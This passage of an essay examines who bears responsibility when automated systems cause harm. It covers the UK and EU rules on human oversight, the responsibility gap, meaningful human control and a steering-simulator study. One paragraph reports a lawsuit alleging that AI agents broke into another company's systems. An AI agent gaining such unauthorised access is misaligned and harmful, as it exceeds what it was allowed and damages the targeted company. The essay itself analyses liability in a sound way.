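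When the car asks the user to take over, the immunity lasts only until the end of a set transition period. The user then legally becomes the driver again, even if they haven't regained an understanding of the traffic, so the Act's fairness depends heavily on the length of that period. Even while the immunity applies, the user must stay fit to drive and is responsible for matters such as insurance.

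The immunity also doesn't cover cars that somebody has to watch. Under the Act, a vehicle drives itself only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Vasquez's job was to monitor the car in this way, and BlueCruise drivers are supposed to do the same, so none of them would have qualified. The Act therefore gives clearer protection to people who may look away than to people whose job is to keep watching. It does restrict marketing that could make drivers think a car is self-driving when it isn't, and such marketing was part of the dispute in Benavides.

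The EU's AI Act instead regulates the quality of the oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too much, and override or stop them. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements are close to the condition *R* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *B*. A company that made someone responsible for overseeing a high-risk AI system without letting them stop it would probably be breaking the law.

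| | UK Automated Vehicles Act | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Authorised self-driving vehicles | High-risk AI, including some safety components in road traffic control and energy supply |
| Effect on the operator | Immunity from most driving offences while the car drives | A right to suitable training, authority and tools, in effect |
| Main gap | Cars that need watching | Most cars, aircraft and ships, which have their own rules |
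| Applies from | Second half of 2027, under the government's plan | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The EU dates come from amendments that legislators agreed in 2026; the original date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026. The AI Act doesn't decide who compensates a victim. For products sold from 9 December 2026, a separate EU directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective software, including AI, without proof of negligence.

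Neither law would have helped the reactor operator. Her plant is not a vehicle, and a controller that only follows rules written by engineers is probably not AI under the EU's definition.

### Harm that nobody foresaw

People are normally responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew enough about what might happen. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that a machine that learns, and so keeps changing its behaviour, may cause harm that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted or prevented. Blaming either would then be unfair, and the machine can't take the blame. Matthias called this a *responsibility gap*.

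Uber knew before the Tempe crash that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk, but its software had no provision for this. The company had trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. An investigator should check for this sort of knowledge before accepting that a harm was unforeseeable.

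Some real gaps in responsibility may remain. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, imagines a woman whose self-driving car takes a detour along a tree-lined street. A child runs out, and the flickering shade delays the sensors. The car asks the woman to take over too late for her to do so, and it hits the child. Porter traces responsibility back to the decision to hand the task to a machine. The people who made that decision, including the user and those who designed and approved the system, later lost control and knowledge, but they had chosen to accept that loss.

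Porter argues that the harm is *attributable* to all of these people, which makes it fair to examine their conduct, but that they are *blameworthy* only if they were negligent or if the purpose of using the machine did not justify the risk to others. A careful developer of a useful system might therefore have to answer for a death without deserving blame.

This closes much of the gap, but it holds anyone who uses such a machine to a demanding standard. It also fits employees poorly. Unlike the woman who chose to let her car drive, the reactor operator never chose the controller. Treating the operator as one of the people who delegated the task would put her back in the crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure she had little control over.

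A court may soon have to consider a similar question about AI agents. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI because its agents had broken into another company's systems. The state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Nobody had planned the break-in, so the case could test how specific a developer's foresight has to be. Courts in negligence cases usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which is easier to prove than foresight of the particular act. The suit is still pending, and a settlement could leave the question open.

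### Meaningful human control

Another reply to Matthias is to design systems so that responsibility gaps don't arise. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for *meaningful human control*. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant people. The *tracing* condition requires responsibility for the system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one human being.

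Uber's test car failed the tracking condition because everyone involved had an overwhelming reason to stop for a person in the road, and the car did not respond to that reason. The tracing condition is easier to abuse, because a careless reading lets a company hold the nearest operator responsible and look no further. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven guard against this by requiring that the person held responsible understand what the system can do and appreciate their own responsibility for it.

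*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) reviews the literature on swarms of rescue drones and their human supervisors, and distinguishes responsibility from control. Operators may remain formally responsible after they have lost any practical chance to interrupt the system or disagree with it. Longo argues that people must be able to understand, contest and answer for what a system does, and that this applies to its design and later review as well as its operation. Logs and sign-offs can record human control without helping anyone exercise judgement. An engineer who chose an alarm limit years before an accident has no control over the system when the accident happens, but can still explain the choice and answer for it.

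Researchers have only begun to measure this. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The drivers repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at 50 km/h. In every automated trial, the car silently failed to detect a motorcyclist and would have hit the motorcyclist unless the driver steered away.

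Each driver tried two ways of sharing the steering, four times each. In the first, driver and automation turned the wheel together, and each could sense the other's force. In the second, the automation gave up control completely when the driver pushed hard enough, then gradually took it back after the driver eased off for more than a second. The second method is uncomfortably similar to the 737 MAX, whose software resumed pushing the nose down soon after pilots released their switch.

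After each trial, drivers rated from 1 to 10 how much control they had, how responsible they felt and how well the car understood their intentions. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt understood. Drivers said they felt less in control when the automation resisted their steering or didn't match their intentions, and more in control when it gently guided them in the direction they wanted to go.

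George and colleagues present this as early evidence for their method, since the drivers were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university. The drivers had also been warned that the automation might fail, and they drove for only about 14 minutes, too short a time for the complacency seen in Tempe to develop. The ratings measure how much control drivers felt they had, and a driver can feel in control just before the car stops responding to their input. The steering forces may be more useful after an accident, because if ordinary cars recorded them, investigators could see whether a driver had tried to intervene and how hard the car had resisted.
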